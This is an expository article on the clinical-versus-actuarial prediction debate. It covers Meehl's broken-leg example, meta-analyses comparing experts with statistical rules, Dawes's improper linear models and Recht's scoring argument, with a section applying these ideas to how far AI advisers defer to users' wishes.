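# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the broken-leg problem for AI judgments of people

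## Expert judgment and statistical rules as two ways to predict what people will do

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a long-running dispute in psychology over whether expert judgment or a statistical rule is the better way to make predictions about a person from facts about them. Paul Meehl (1920–2003), a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the dispute its modern form. In one of his examples, a clinic must decide whether to offer psychotherapy to a patient named Jones. A formula based on the records of earlier patients gives Jones a 0.75 chance of responding, but the staff have doubts. The clinic has to choose whether to rely on the formula or on the staff's judgment.

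In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) argue that using both expert judgment and a statistical rule helps only when the two agree. In their example, an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, but the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school cannot both admit him and reject him. Grove and Meehl report that in most settings the two methods disagree in a sizable percentage of cases.

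### Two ways of combining facts

Clinical judgment means combining the facts of a case in one's head to reach a prediction, whatever the judge's profession. A parole board that talks over a prisoner's file is exercising clinical judgment. An actuarial rule, or statistical rule, is a fixed procedure that uses the outcomes of past cases to turn recorded facts into a prediction. The simplest kind is a table. For example, a clinic finds earlier patients who share a new patient's age, diagnosis and history, and counts how many of them improved. A regression equation is more flexible. It multiplies each fact by a weight estimated from past outcomes and adds up the results. Anyone who applies the rule correctly to the same record gets the same answer.

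A procedure can follow fixed rules without being actuarial. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit that depends on an income threshold. A computer could apply that rule, but the rule involves no forecast from past cases.

Meehl's distinction concerns how someone combines the facts, though people often mistake it for a distinction between kinds of fact, with test scores counted as statistical and interviews as clinical. A formula can include a skilled clinician's rating, as Grove and Meehl point out, and it can also include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn". One of their examples is a 30-item scale that the researcher Wittman published in 1941 to predict which patients with schizophrenia would benefit from electroshock therapy. Some items, such as how long the illness had lasted, were fairly objective. Another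 recorded a psychiatrist's opinion, in Freudian terms, on whether the patient's character was more anal or more oral. Once a psychiatrist had written that opinion down, however speculative it was, the scale could count it like any other item. Conversely, a psychologist who looks over a sheet of test scores and forms an impression is using clinical judgment, even though every input is a number.

So the doubts about Jones can become part of the formula. If they come from a sense that he is evasive, the clinic could rate every new patient for evasiveness and check, after a few hundred cases, whether evasive patients do worse.

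Meehl's question, as Recht reconstructs it, was limited to predictions with a small number of possible outcomes, where the clinician and the rule work from the same data and are scored on their average performance over many cases. Under these conditions, statistical rules have usually equalled or beaten the experts. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient. Clinicians may also be needed to collect the data, since someone has to notice a frightened expression before it can be recorded.

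### Terms for judging a prediction

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in the group a case is assigned to. If 60 of every 100 patients at the clinic respond to therapy, the base rate is 60%, and that is the natural first estimate of Jones's chance of responding before anyone looks at him more closely. But Jones belongs to many groups. Men of his age may respond at one rate and people with his diagnosis at another, and Grove and Meehl concede that choosing among such groups is a real problem.

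A rule also needs testing on new cases. A formula with many adjustable weights will fit the records used to build it very closely, including patterns that arose by chance. If the few left-handed patients in those records all happened to recover, the formula may predict recovery more often for left-handed patients. Researchers guard against this by testing the rule on patients whose records were not used to build it.

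*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that prove right. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of patients whom a model assigns a 30% chance of some event. If the model is well calibrated, 30% of them go on to have it. By the same standard, the 0.75 figure for Jones is sound if about three quarters of the patients given that figure respond.

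A rule can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a clinic decide whom to treat. If 60% of patients respond to treatment, a rule that gives every patient a 60% chance is calibrated but does not distinguish those who will respond from those who won't. The usual measure of how well a rule tells people apart is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the rule ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. With an AUC of 0.8, the rule ranks the patient who responded higher in four out of five such pairs. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, which applies the AUC to breast cancer risk, describes 0.5 as no ability to discriminate and 1 as perfect discrimination. The AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every probability a rule produces would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because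 the patients would stay in the same order.

*Private information* means facts that one party to a decision has and the other party, or the rule, lacks. For example, Jones may have told a nurse that he dislikes talking about his family, which the formula doesn't include. An *override* is a decision to depart from what the rule recommends in a particular case, as when the staff turn Jones away despite his 0.75. Private information is the best reason for an override, and an expert who is less accurate than the rule overall may still have some. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm feasible in a given setting, regardless of which is more accurate on average.

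### Where the dispute came from

Psychologists were arguing about statistical prediction before Meehl. Gordon Allport of Harvard used his 1939 presidential address to the American Psychological Association to attack the habit of inferring an individual's chances from group figures. *The Psychologist's Frame of Reference* (Allport, 1940) gives the example of John Brown, a prisoner who may be paroled. Of the men with a history like John's, 72% make good. Many psychologists would conclude that John has a 72% chance, which Allport called an obvious error because the figure is "merely an actuarial statement" and gives no information about John himself. He argued that if human conduct has causes, John is bound either to succeed or to fail, so his real chance is zero or 100%, and someone who knew his attitudes and surroundings well enough could say which. Similarly, Allport wrote, if seven in ten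 Americans go to the cinema each week, it does not follow that his own chance of going is seven in ten.

In the same address, Allport also told clinicians to check their judgments rigorously, because the validity of clinical predictions was rarely known, and to explain the grounds for the predictions that came true.

In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the best-known reply to critics of medical statistics who said that each patient is unique, which leaves nothing to count. In a passage that Recht quotes, Hill answered that if this were so, the clinical approach would fail too, because a doctor chooses a treatment based on what happened to earlier patients, perhaps two or three, perhaps twenty. On this view, clinical experience is a kind of counting with a small sample and no written record.

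Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics are relevant to a decision about one person. A patient whose doctor proposes a dangerous operation will ask how often it works and how many people die of it. A doctor who replied that percentages are irrelevant because the patient is unique would be evading the question. Grove and Meehl also imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five. The prisoner will play only once, but still has every reason to choose the revolver with one bullet.

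These examples rebut much of Allport's case. John's future may already be settled, but the parole board does not know how, and 72% is a fair statement of what it can expect given what it does know. Allport's demand for better facts still stands, because a board that understood John's attitudes might well improve on 72%. Only a comparison of forecasts with outcomes can show whether experts in practice have such facts and use them well.

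Meehl was well placed to insist on that comparison. Freud's ideas had drawn him to psychology as a schoolboy, but the faculty who then trained him at Minnesota were behaviourist, statistical and strongly anti-Freudian. He lectured on the conflict in 1947 and, after struggling to find a publisher, brought out *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique, and that a clinician might notice something in a patient that no formula contained. But however clinicians arrive at their predictions, we can count how often the predictions come true. The retrospective article *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) concluded that his early reading of the evidence had stood up extremely well, and that nobody had significantly improved on his defence of applying group frequencies to individuals.

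### The question for AI

People now bring decisions about their own lives to language models, which gives the AI roughly the role the formula had in Meehl's clinic. Suppose that an AI judges better than most of its users on average. A user who disagrees with it is like the staff who doubted the formula, but differs greatly from them in that the case is his own. The staff may know a few things about Jones that are missing from the formula, but Jones knows a great deal about himself, and an AI may know little beyond what he has typed. The AI's better average does not show that this user is wrong on this point.

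A *contrary wish* is a user's stated preference for something other than what the AI judges best for them. *Deference* is acting on another party's choice instead of one's own estimate. Whether the AI should defer to a contrary wish depends on why the user holds it. For example, a user might ask about a better-paid job in another city. The AI recommends accepting, but the user would rather stay.

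The wish may reflect a fact the user has not mentioned. For example, the user's father may have fallen ill and need someone nearby. If the AI learned this, it would change its own estimate.

It may express a value, as when the user knows everything the AI knows but cares more about old friends than the salary. The forecasts about money and career can then all be correct even though the recommendation doesn't suit this person.

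Or it may come from a mistake. For example, the user may believe rents in the new city are twice what they are, and would gladly move if they knew the true figure.

The user might type the same sentence in each case, but a good adviser would respond differently, by asking about the father and revising the estimate, leaving the user to weigh friends against salary, or supplying the correct rent. Always standing firm or always giving way will therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studies advice on questions with no correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake, and names two extremes. In *conviction* the model asserts its own position regardless of the request, and in *compliance* it adopts the user's view. With the job offer, a model at the first extreme would disregard the user's attachment to old friends, and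 a model at the second would leave the error about rents uncorrected.

*SIGMA* (2026) includes a sample specification, a written statement of how a model should behave, that tries to avoid both. Under it, the model should point out risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice, because the user has to live with the consequences. This is a sensible way to allow for both the user's possible mistakes and their values. It helps less when the user knows a fact that would have changed the advice, unless the model also asks about such facts.

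The three are hard to tell apart from outside, and economists have met the same difficulty in the theory of paternalism. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) considers a planner who can impose one option on everybody or let people choose. The planner sees only public facts, while the people choosing have private information but make errors. One of the paper's examples is medical guidelines. A guideline recommends treatment based on a few recorded characteristics, while the clinician sees more of the patient but may use that information badly. Leaving the choice to clinicians would be better if they used the information perfectly. Because they do not, either arrangement may be better.

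A result that Manski proved in 1997 shows that the average success rates of two treatments don't determine whether people would do better by choosing for themselves. If treatment A would succeed for 60% of people and treatment B for 50%, giving everyone A yields 60%, while letting people choose could yield anything from 10% to 100%. Both extremes are possible when 10% of people would succeed with either treatment and everyone else with only one. The rate is 100% if everyone picks a treatment that works for them, and 10% if everyone who can choose wrongly does. In general, if C is the sum of the two success rates, the success rate under free choice lies between max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1). Hardly anyone chooses as badly as the lower limit requires, so it should not be read as a forecast.

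Observing people's choices does not fully reveal their preferences. Even a fully informed and rational choice shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as much as the others available. If people can make errors, an unusual preference and an ordinary mistake can lead to the same choice. Unlike Manski and Sheshinski's planner, an AI in conversation can ask the user for reasons, though people cannot always give them.

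### Behaviour, outcomes and what is good for someone

Predicting what someone will do is different from predicting an outcome, and both are different from judging what is good for the person. Whether Jones will keep his therapy appointments is a question about behaviour, and whether therapy will relieve his symptoms is a question about an outcome. Whether he ought to have therapy depends on both answers and on how much he minds the symptoms and the time and money therapy would take.

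Some clinicians object to statistical rules because their job is to change behaviour, not merely to predict it. Grove and Meehl rightly answer that choosing a treatment already assumes a prediction about its effects. Any judgment about a person's good therefore requires a forecast, but it also depends on what the person values. In their story of a dangerous operation, the patient remarks that if five in a hundred die, the risk may not be worth taking, even though the illness is irksome. Statistics can provide the death rate, but the patient has to decide how much relief would justify the risk.

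Most of the research that followed Meehl compared forecasts with recorded outcomes, such as parole violations, students' grades or patients' remission. No later outcome can show in the same way whether the user who turned down the better-paid job was right to care more about old friends. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore directly relevant to a user's wish that contradicts a forecast if the wish rests on a fact or a mistake, but much less relevant if it rests on a value.

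## Why statistical rules beat experts on average

### The comparisons, from 1928 to 2025

The earliest comparison Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess recorded 21 facts about each prisoner, including his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable fact. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

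Prison psychiatrists also predicted how men would do on parole. One psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men expected to succeed, but only 30% of those expected to fail. A colleague's figures were 80% and 51%. With ten points as the dividing line, the figures for Burgess's score were 86% and 51%. The score also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, which will have raised their accuracy if they skipped the harder ones. Grove and Meehl, who put the sample at 3,000 men and count three psychiatrists, say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

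In several early studies, the experts had more information than the rule used. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but for men the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades.

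The gap was much wider in Wittman's study of electroshock therapy, even though the prediction scale relied partly on psychiatrists' impressions. The scale and the hospital staff each predicted which of five outcome categories, from unimproved to full remission, a patient would fall into. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the staff for 52%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of patients' outcomes, which would have made the staff appear more accurate than they were.

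By 1954, when Meehl's book appeared, researchers had made about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat clinical judgment in every one, although many of the equations did not use the best weights. Meehl had counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but its results were overstated and it should have counted as a tie. In about three fifths of later studies, the statistical method was significantly better, and in the rest the two were roughly equal.

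Grove and four colleagues later collected 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. Grove and Meehl summarised the results in 1996, and the full report appeared in 2000. The team took the median difference within each study as its result, and declared a winner only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice. The margin was equivalent to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%, or to a correlation with the outcome of .57 instead of .50. Recht gives the margin as five percentage points, which is too low. Rules won 64 studies, clinicians won eight, and 64 were about equal.

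In nearly half the studies, the expert did about as well as the rule. But in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more information than they did. Grove had hoped to find fields in which clinicians excelled, but the eight studies in which they beat the rule had nothing obvious in common. He and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well clinicians did compared with the rule.

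Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached similar results in 2006. Recht reports that statistics did better in 52% of their 48 comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an overview for forensic psychologists, puts the average gain in accuracy at about 10% in Grove's review and 13% in Ægisdóttir's. For violent or criminal behaviour, the gain in Ægisdóttir's review was 17%.

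The older evidence on crime has serious weaknesses. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments. Two thirds of the studies behind those reviews dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many treated a court's or agency's decision as an expert's prediction, although a judge may release someone for reasons unrelated to risk.

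In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by registering their methods in advance and including only studies that directly compared the two. This left 31 studies covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did, and the result held after they accounted for weak studies. A statistically significant difference can still be small, so this confirms the direction of the older findings more firmly than their size.

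A rule can beat an expert and still predict badly. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the ratings faculty later gave the students. An equation using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but the pattern is typical. A dean who heard of such results replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a small improvement is still an improvement, and that the dean had no reason to believe anyone could predict the rest, since much of what happens to a bright 20-year-old depends on luck.

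Tools for predicting violence have the same limits. In a 2012 analysis of 24,827 people, cited by Palo Alto University, only 41% of those classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Low-risk classifications were right 91% of the time. Tool designers also tend to report predictive validity for their own tools that is about twice as high as independent researchers find.

### Where experts lose accuracy

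In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated nine features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but an equation that combined the doctors' own ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival. The doctors had picked out useful features but failed to combine them well, and Dawes thinks this is true of experts in general.

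Statistical rules beat experts on average partly because people weight the same facts differently from case to case. An admissions officer may give most weight to grades in one file and be swayed by a warm letter in the next. To measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, researchers fit an equation to a judge's past predictions, ignoring the outcomes, and then use the equation in place of the judge. The equation applies the judge's usual weights identically every time. If the judge's departures from those weights were insights, the equation should do worse than the judge. In one study, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts, and the equations outperformed every judge they were modeled on. In another, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to decide whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and the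 equations beat 26 of them.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then asked how good the judges' usual weights were. For each study they built 10,000 equations with random weights, fixing only each weight's direction, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. The table shows Dawes's average correlations between predictions and outcomes. The fifth column shows ordinary regression, with weights estimated from some cases and tested on others.

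| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equations copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
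| Values of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own. The judges' sense of which facts mattered most therefore added little, and much of the improvement came from weighing the facts the same way in every case.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, divide a judgment more finely into a part that follows a weighted sum of the facts, a random part, and a part that is consistent but does not fit any weighted sum. An expert's feel for patterns should appear in this last part, for example if a clinician reliably treats a certain combination of test scores as a warning sign. Studies have consistently found that only the weighted-sum part is related to accuracy. These studies use facts that have already been listed and coded, so they cannot show whether an expert's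 intuition picks up facts missing from the list.

Experts also rely on facts that do not predict the outcome. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, an interviewer met each prisoner up for parole and rated his prospects and the risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the men released failed within a year, but no rating had a correlation above .06 with any of the outcomes. An equation using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached .22, which is still low. The interviewers had access to those three facts, but whatever they added from the interview seems to have made their ratings less predictive than the facts alone.

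Giving experts a fixed list of factors to consider can prevent some of this loss. In *structured professional judgment*, an assessor rates a set of risk factors supported by research, then makes an overall judgment without a formula. Palo Alto University reports that these judgments predict violence about as well as actuarial tools. People can apparently combine facts tolerably well when someone else has chosen the facts, so the poor record of unaided experts should not count against every use of human judgment.

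A third cause is that experts get little feedback, and what they get can mislead. An admissions committee never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. It does see the students it admitted, and may credit its own judgment when they flourish, though their training also helped them. A prediction can also bring about its own outcome, as in Dawes's example of a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets a small tip. Experts also remember their routine misses less well than the striking exceptions they predicted correctly. Dawes advises clinicians to write down their predictions about their own patients and check them later.

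The last row of the table suggests that feedback may matter a lot. People estimated the value of an ellipse from its size, shape and shade, and learned the right answer after every attempt. Their estimates had a correlation of .84 with the true values, far higher than for any professional group in the table. But the task was also much easier, because a fixed formula set the values and luck played no part. Feedback can't teach a parole board to predict chance events, such as which old friends a man will run into in his first days out of prison.

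A few outstanding experts might beat the rules even though the average expert doesn't. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, but none beat the best equation. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and they were right about 74% of the time. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right answer for 80% of the firms, and only nine officers beat that. So some experts do outperform a crude rule, but an expert who claims to be one of them needs a record of predictions to prove it.

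### Why rough weights are often enough

Equal weights did better than regression in three of the four rows of Dawes's table where both figures appear. This is surprising, because regression is designed to find the best weights. An example from Dawes helps explain it. One applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. The scores have to be put on a common scale before they are added, because a good grade average is only a point or so higher than a poor one, while test scores vary by hundreds, so a sum of the raw numbers would be useless.

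Suppose that test scores average 650 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100, and that grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant is 1.0 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.2. The second is 0.3 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.1. If the test counts double, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4. If grades count double, they are −0.6 and 1.9. The second applicant has the higher total in all three cases, and the first would lead only if the test counted more than about 2.3 times as much as grades.

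Over many applicants, equal weights can predict nearly as well as the best weights. Suppose a school uses a standardised test score, X, and a standardised grade average, Y, that are uncorrelated. If 2X + Y is the best weighting for predicting later success, totals from X + Y will have a correlation of 3/√10, or about .95, with the best totals. So if the best totals had a correlation of .50 with success, equally weighted totals would have a correlation of about .47. Even if the school got the weights backwards and used X + 2Y, its totals would have a correlation of .80 with the best totals, and so of .40 with success. When X and Y are positively correlated, as they often are in practice, the choice of weights matters even less.

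Getting the direction wrong reduces accuracy much more. A school that used X − Y, and so marked applicants down for good grades, would reach only about .16. Experts usually know the direction, for example that good grades are a good sign and earlier convictions a bad one, and this is most of what they need to write a rough rule.

Careful weighting is worthwhile when good data are plentiful, but regression estimates its weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates are unreliable. Dawes suggests that regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact before it outperforms equal weights on new people. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students and ten facts, equal weights did better. Regression clearly did better in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. Grove and Meehl also found that weighted equations did best across the 136 studies, ahead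 of unweighted sums of raw scores.

One of Dawes's rules needs no estimated weights. It predicts how happy a couple is by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In a study where one partner from each of 42 couples had kept count, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with two of the 30 happy ones. In a later Oregon sample, the difference correlated .40 with happiness, though neither count was a significant predictor alone.

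Dawes also recommends equal weights where nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping an attacker, injuring the person hit and endangering bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better on all three than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Equal weighting was a good way to settle the dispute, but it was a compromise between people's values, and no record of outcomes could have shown it to be correct.

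### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition. Suppose a forecaster must predict whether each of many people will have some outcome, such as responding to therapy. The forecaster may use only the recorded facts about a person, written x, and must give the same prediction to everyone with the same x. A judge scores each prediction and averages the scores.

One common measure is the *Brier score*. If p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a person who has the outcome and 0 for a person who does not, the penalty is (p − y)². A lower average is better. Take all the people with the same x, and let q be the share of them who have the outcome. The forecaster pays (1 − p)² for that share and p² for everyone else, so the average penalty for the group is

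q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only p, and the term (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. The best prediction is therefore the outcome rate among people with the same recorded facts. The remaining penalty, q(1 − q), is unavoidable for anyone who cannot tell these people apart.

Suppose that 75 of 100 patients with Jones's record respond to therapy. Predicting 0.75 for each gives an average penalty of 0.1875, while predicting 0.9 for each raises it to 0.21. Inconsistency also raises the penalty. If a clinician predicted 0.9 for half of these patients and 0.6 for the other half, with no real basis for the split, the predictions would be right on average, but the average penalty would again be 0.21.

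Other ways of scoring lead to different predictions, but these still depend only on q. If the score is the number of right answers, the forecaster should predict a response whenever q is above one half. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat whenever q is above 0.1. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the way predictions are scored determines the best method for making them.

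### How much the terms of the contest explain

Recht argues that Meehl's contest is rigged in favor of statistical rules. It allows only a few possible outcomes, requires facts that a machine can read, and scores predictions by averages, so he finds it unsurprising that the rules win.

But the derivation describes the best prediction for anyone restricted to the facts in x, and a clinician who had learned the outcome rates could make that prediction as well as any formula, so it does not show that clinicians must lose. It also does not guarantee that a real rule will come close to the best prediction. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, and he had data on 3,000 men, too few to give a reliable rate for each combination. He added points instead, which may be far from the best rule. Only checking could show whether his score or the psychiatrists came closer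 to the true rates.

The clinicians' extra information is stronger evidence against the claim that the comparison was unfair to them. Meehl's terms gave both sides the same facts, but in most of the studies that Grove collected, the clinicians had more. In principle, more facts can only help. If a clinician could divide the 100 patients like Jones into 50 with a 95% chance of responding and 50 with a 55% chance, the average penalty would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1475. Clinicians in these studies had this kind of opportunity but usually tied or lost, and the scoring rules cannot explain why.

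Real information can also make predictions worse if the clinician gives it too much weight. Suppose the clinician who says 0.9 for half of these patients and 0.6 for the rest has noticed a real difference between the two groups. These predictions have a lower average penalty than saying 0.75 for everyone only if the groups' response rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which is half the difference the clinician claimed.

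The studies leave out the open-ended questions for which Meehl still wanted clinicians, so Recht's objection does defeat any claim that rules give a better understanding of people in general. The recorded outcome can also differ from the one that matters. Parole studies count only recorded offences, which Dawes and colleagues say are a small minority of those committed, so a rule that predicts recorded offences well may be less accurate at predicting who actually commits crimes.

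Scoring by averages is easier to defend because the score can give more weight to more harmful errors. But a count of correct answers can mislead when two methods use different thresholds. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis probably arise because the two call a patient ill at different levels of suspicion. The better choice then depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. Recht adds that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that no score includes. That is a good reason to ask who chose the score, but it does not make the doctor's forecasts more accurate.

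A rule also works only if the future resembles the past, which may be its most serious practical weakness. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the people they serve keep changing. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they can become ineffective within years. He also warns that professionals who follow rules all day may lose the skill to notice when one has failed. The studies in the large reviews mostly tested rules under good conditions, so a clinic using an old formula cannot assume it still has the advantage those studies found.

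The need for machine-readable facts limits statistical rules less than it did in Meehl's time. In 1986 he remarked that computers could barely recognise printed characters, but today language models can process a patient's written notes. Some facts are still available only to someone who sees the patient in person. Dawes and colleagues describe a medical study in which an intensive care specialist predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had taken the patient's history and examined the patient, and may have noticed useful signs that the system did not include. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed such specialists at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

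## When a single fact should overturn the rule

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl thought a clinician should sometimes overrule a formula, and he gave a famous example. In his 1954 book, as Recht retells it, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate from 0.90 to almost zero. Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and asked what makes the broken leg so convincing and how often a clinician has evidence that good. He concluded that we should override a formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

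The broken leg is missing from the formula because it is rare. Suppose Professor Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in a thousand. A researcher with records of 500 Fridays would probably have no such case, and so could not estimate a weight for it. Even with far more records, adding the fact would hardly improve the formula. Predicting every week that Glotz will go to the movies would be right 900 times in 1,000, and a formula that included broken legs would be right 901 times. A researcher who keeps only the facts that noticeably raise accuracy would drop this one, even though it determines the correct prediction on the Friday when his leg is broken.

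We can trust the new prediction without a table of cinema attendance among people with broken legs. Meehl explained that we already have something as good as a table. Almost everyone has known or heard of many people with broken legs, and knows that they stay off their feet. A clinician who corrects the formula is therefore still relying on past cases, though nobody has written them down and they come from outside the formula's records.

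This also settles the usually hard choice of which group to use for the estimate. Glotz belongs to both the keen filmgoers, who nearly always go to the cinema on Fridays, and the people with broken legs, who hardly ever do. We have no figures for keen filmgoers with broken legs, but we don't need them, because a broken leg keeps keen filmgoers at home as surely as anyone else.

### What makes an exception convincing

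In a *broken-leg case*, a fact the rule does not use makes the rule's prediction clearly wrong. Meehl listed four features that make his example a true case. The fact is objective, since an X-ray shows whether the leg is broken and two doctors will agree. Its effect is nearly certain. The effect holds for all kinds of people, whatever their age, temperament or taste in films. The prediction relies on common knowledge about what people can do with a broken leg, not on a doubtful theory.

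He contrasted this with the arguments clinicians actually bring to case conferences, such as that Jones has a problem with mother-figures. Suppose a psychologist concludes from Jones's dreams and his answers to an inkblot test that he has an unresolved conflict of this kind. Because Jones's therapist is an older woman, the psychologist expects him to do badly and doubts the formula's 0.75.

This claim has none of the four features. Nobody can observe the conflict directly, and a colleague who read the same answers might find a fear of authority instead. Even if Jones has the conflict, its effect is far from certain. One could argue that an older woman is the best therapist for him because the conflict will come up in the sessions. The effect probably also differs between patients, depending on how much they want to change and how the therapist handles their hostility. The argument also depends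 on psychoanalytic theory, which many psychologists reject.

Doubt about whether the fact is true weakens the prediction even when the theory is right. Suppose 40% of patients with such a conflict respond to therapy, compared with 80% of other patients, and the psychologist has a 70% chance of being right about Jones. Jones's chance of responding is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.52. The clinic should still expect him to respond, even though it accepts the psychologist's theory and thinks the diagnosis is probably right. With the broken leg, a 1% chance that the report is false leaves Glotz's chance of going at about 0.01.

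Many facts fall between these two examples. In business forecasting, *broken-leg cue* has become a general term for something the forecaster knows and the model lacks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives a supply shortage, a recent change of trend and a planned promotion as examples. Meehl's features separate them quite well. A shop with no stock will sell nothing, whatever the product or customers, so a severe shortage is as strong a reason to overrule the model as a broken leg. A promotion is an objective fact, but the size of its effect varies between products. A change of trend may be only a forecaster's impression of the last few points on a chart, and the next few may reverse it.

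*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on figures for women with a particular genetic mutation. A laboratory can objectively detect the mutation, which greatly raises the risk, but 13 in 100 women who have it would not get the disease. The doctors could give such a precise number only because researchers had counted cases. So a doctor who sets aside an ordinary risk table because of the mutation is replacing one actuarial rule with a better one, which is much easier to justify than replacing a rule with a hunch.

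### How many exceptions there can be

Meehl also argued that a rule can have only so many exceptions, however good any particular one is. If 75% of the patients with Jones's score respond to therapy, only a limited number of them can belong to groups that mostly fail.

Let s be the share of these patients who belong to some exceptional group, p the success rate in that group, and r the success rate among the rest. The two groups together must produce the overall rate, so

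sp + (1 − s)r = 0.75, which gives s = (r − 0.75)/(r − p).

The share s is largest when everyone outside the exceptional group succeeds (r = 1), which gives a limit of 0.25/(1 − p). The exceptional patients can therefore make up at most half of the total if half of them succeed, and at most a quarter if none do.

These limits are generous because no clinic has patients who are certain to respond. The last column below shows the share when 85% of the other patients succeed, which is still optimistic.

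| Success rate in the exceptional group | Largest possible share of patients | Share if 85% of the others succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 12% |
| 25% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |

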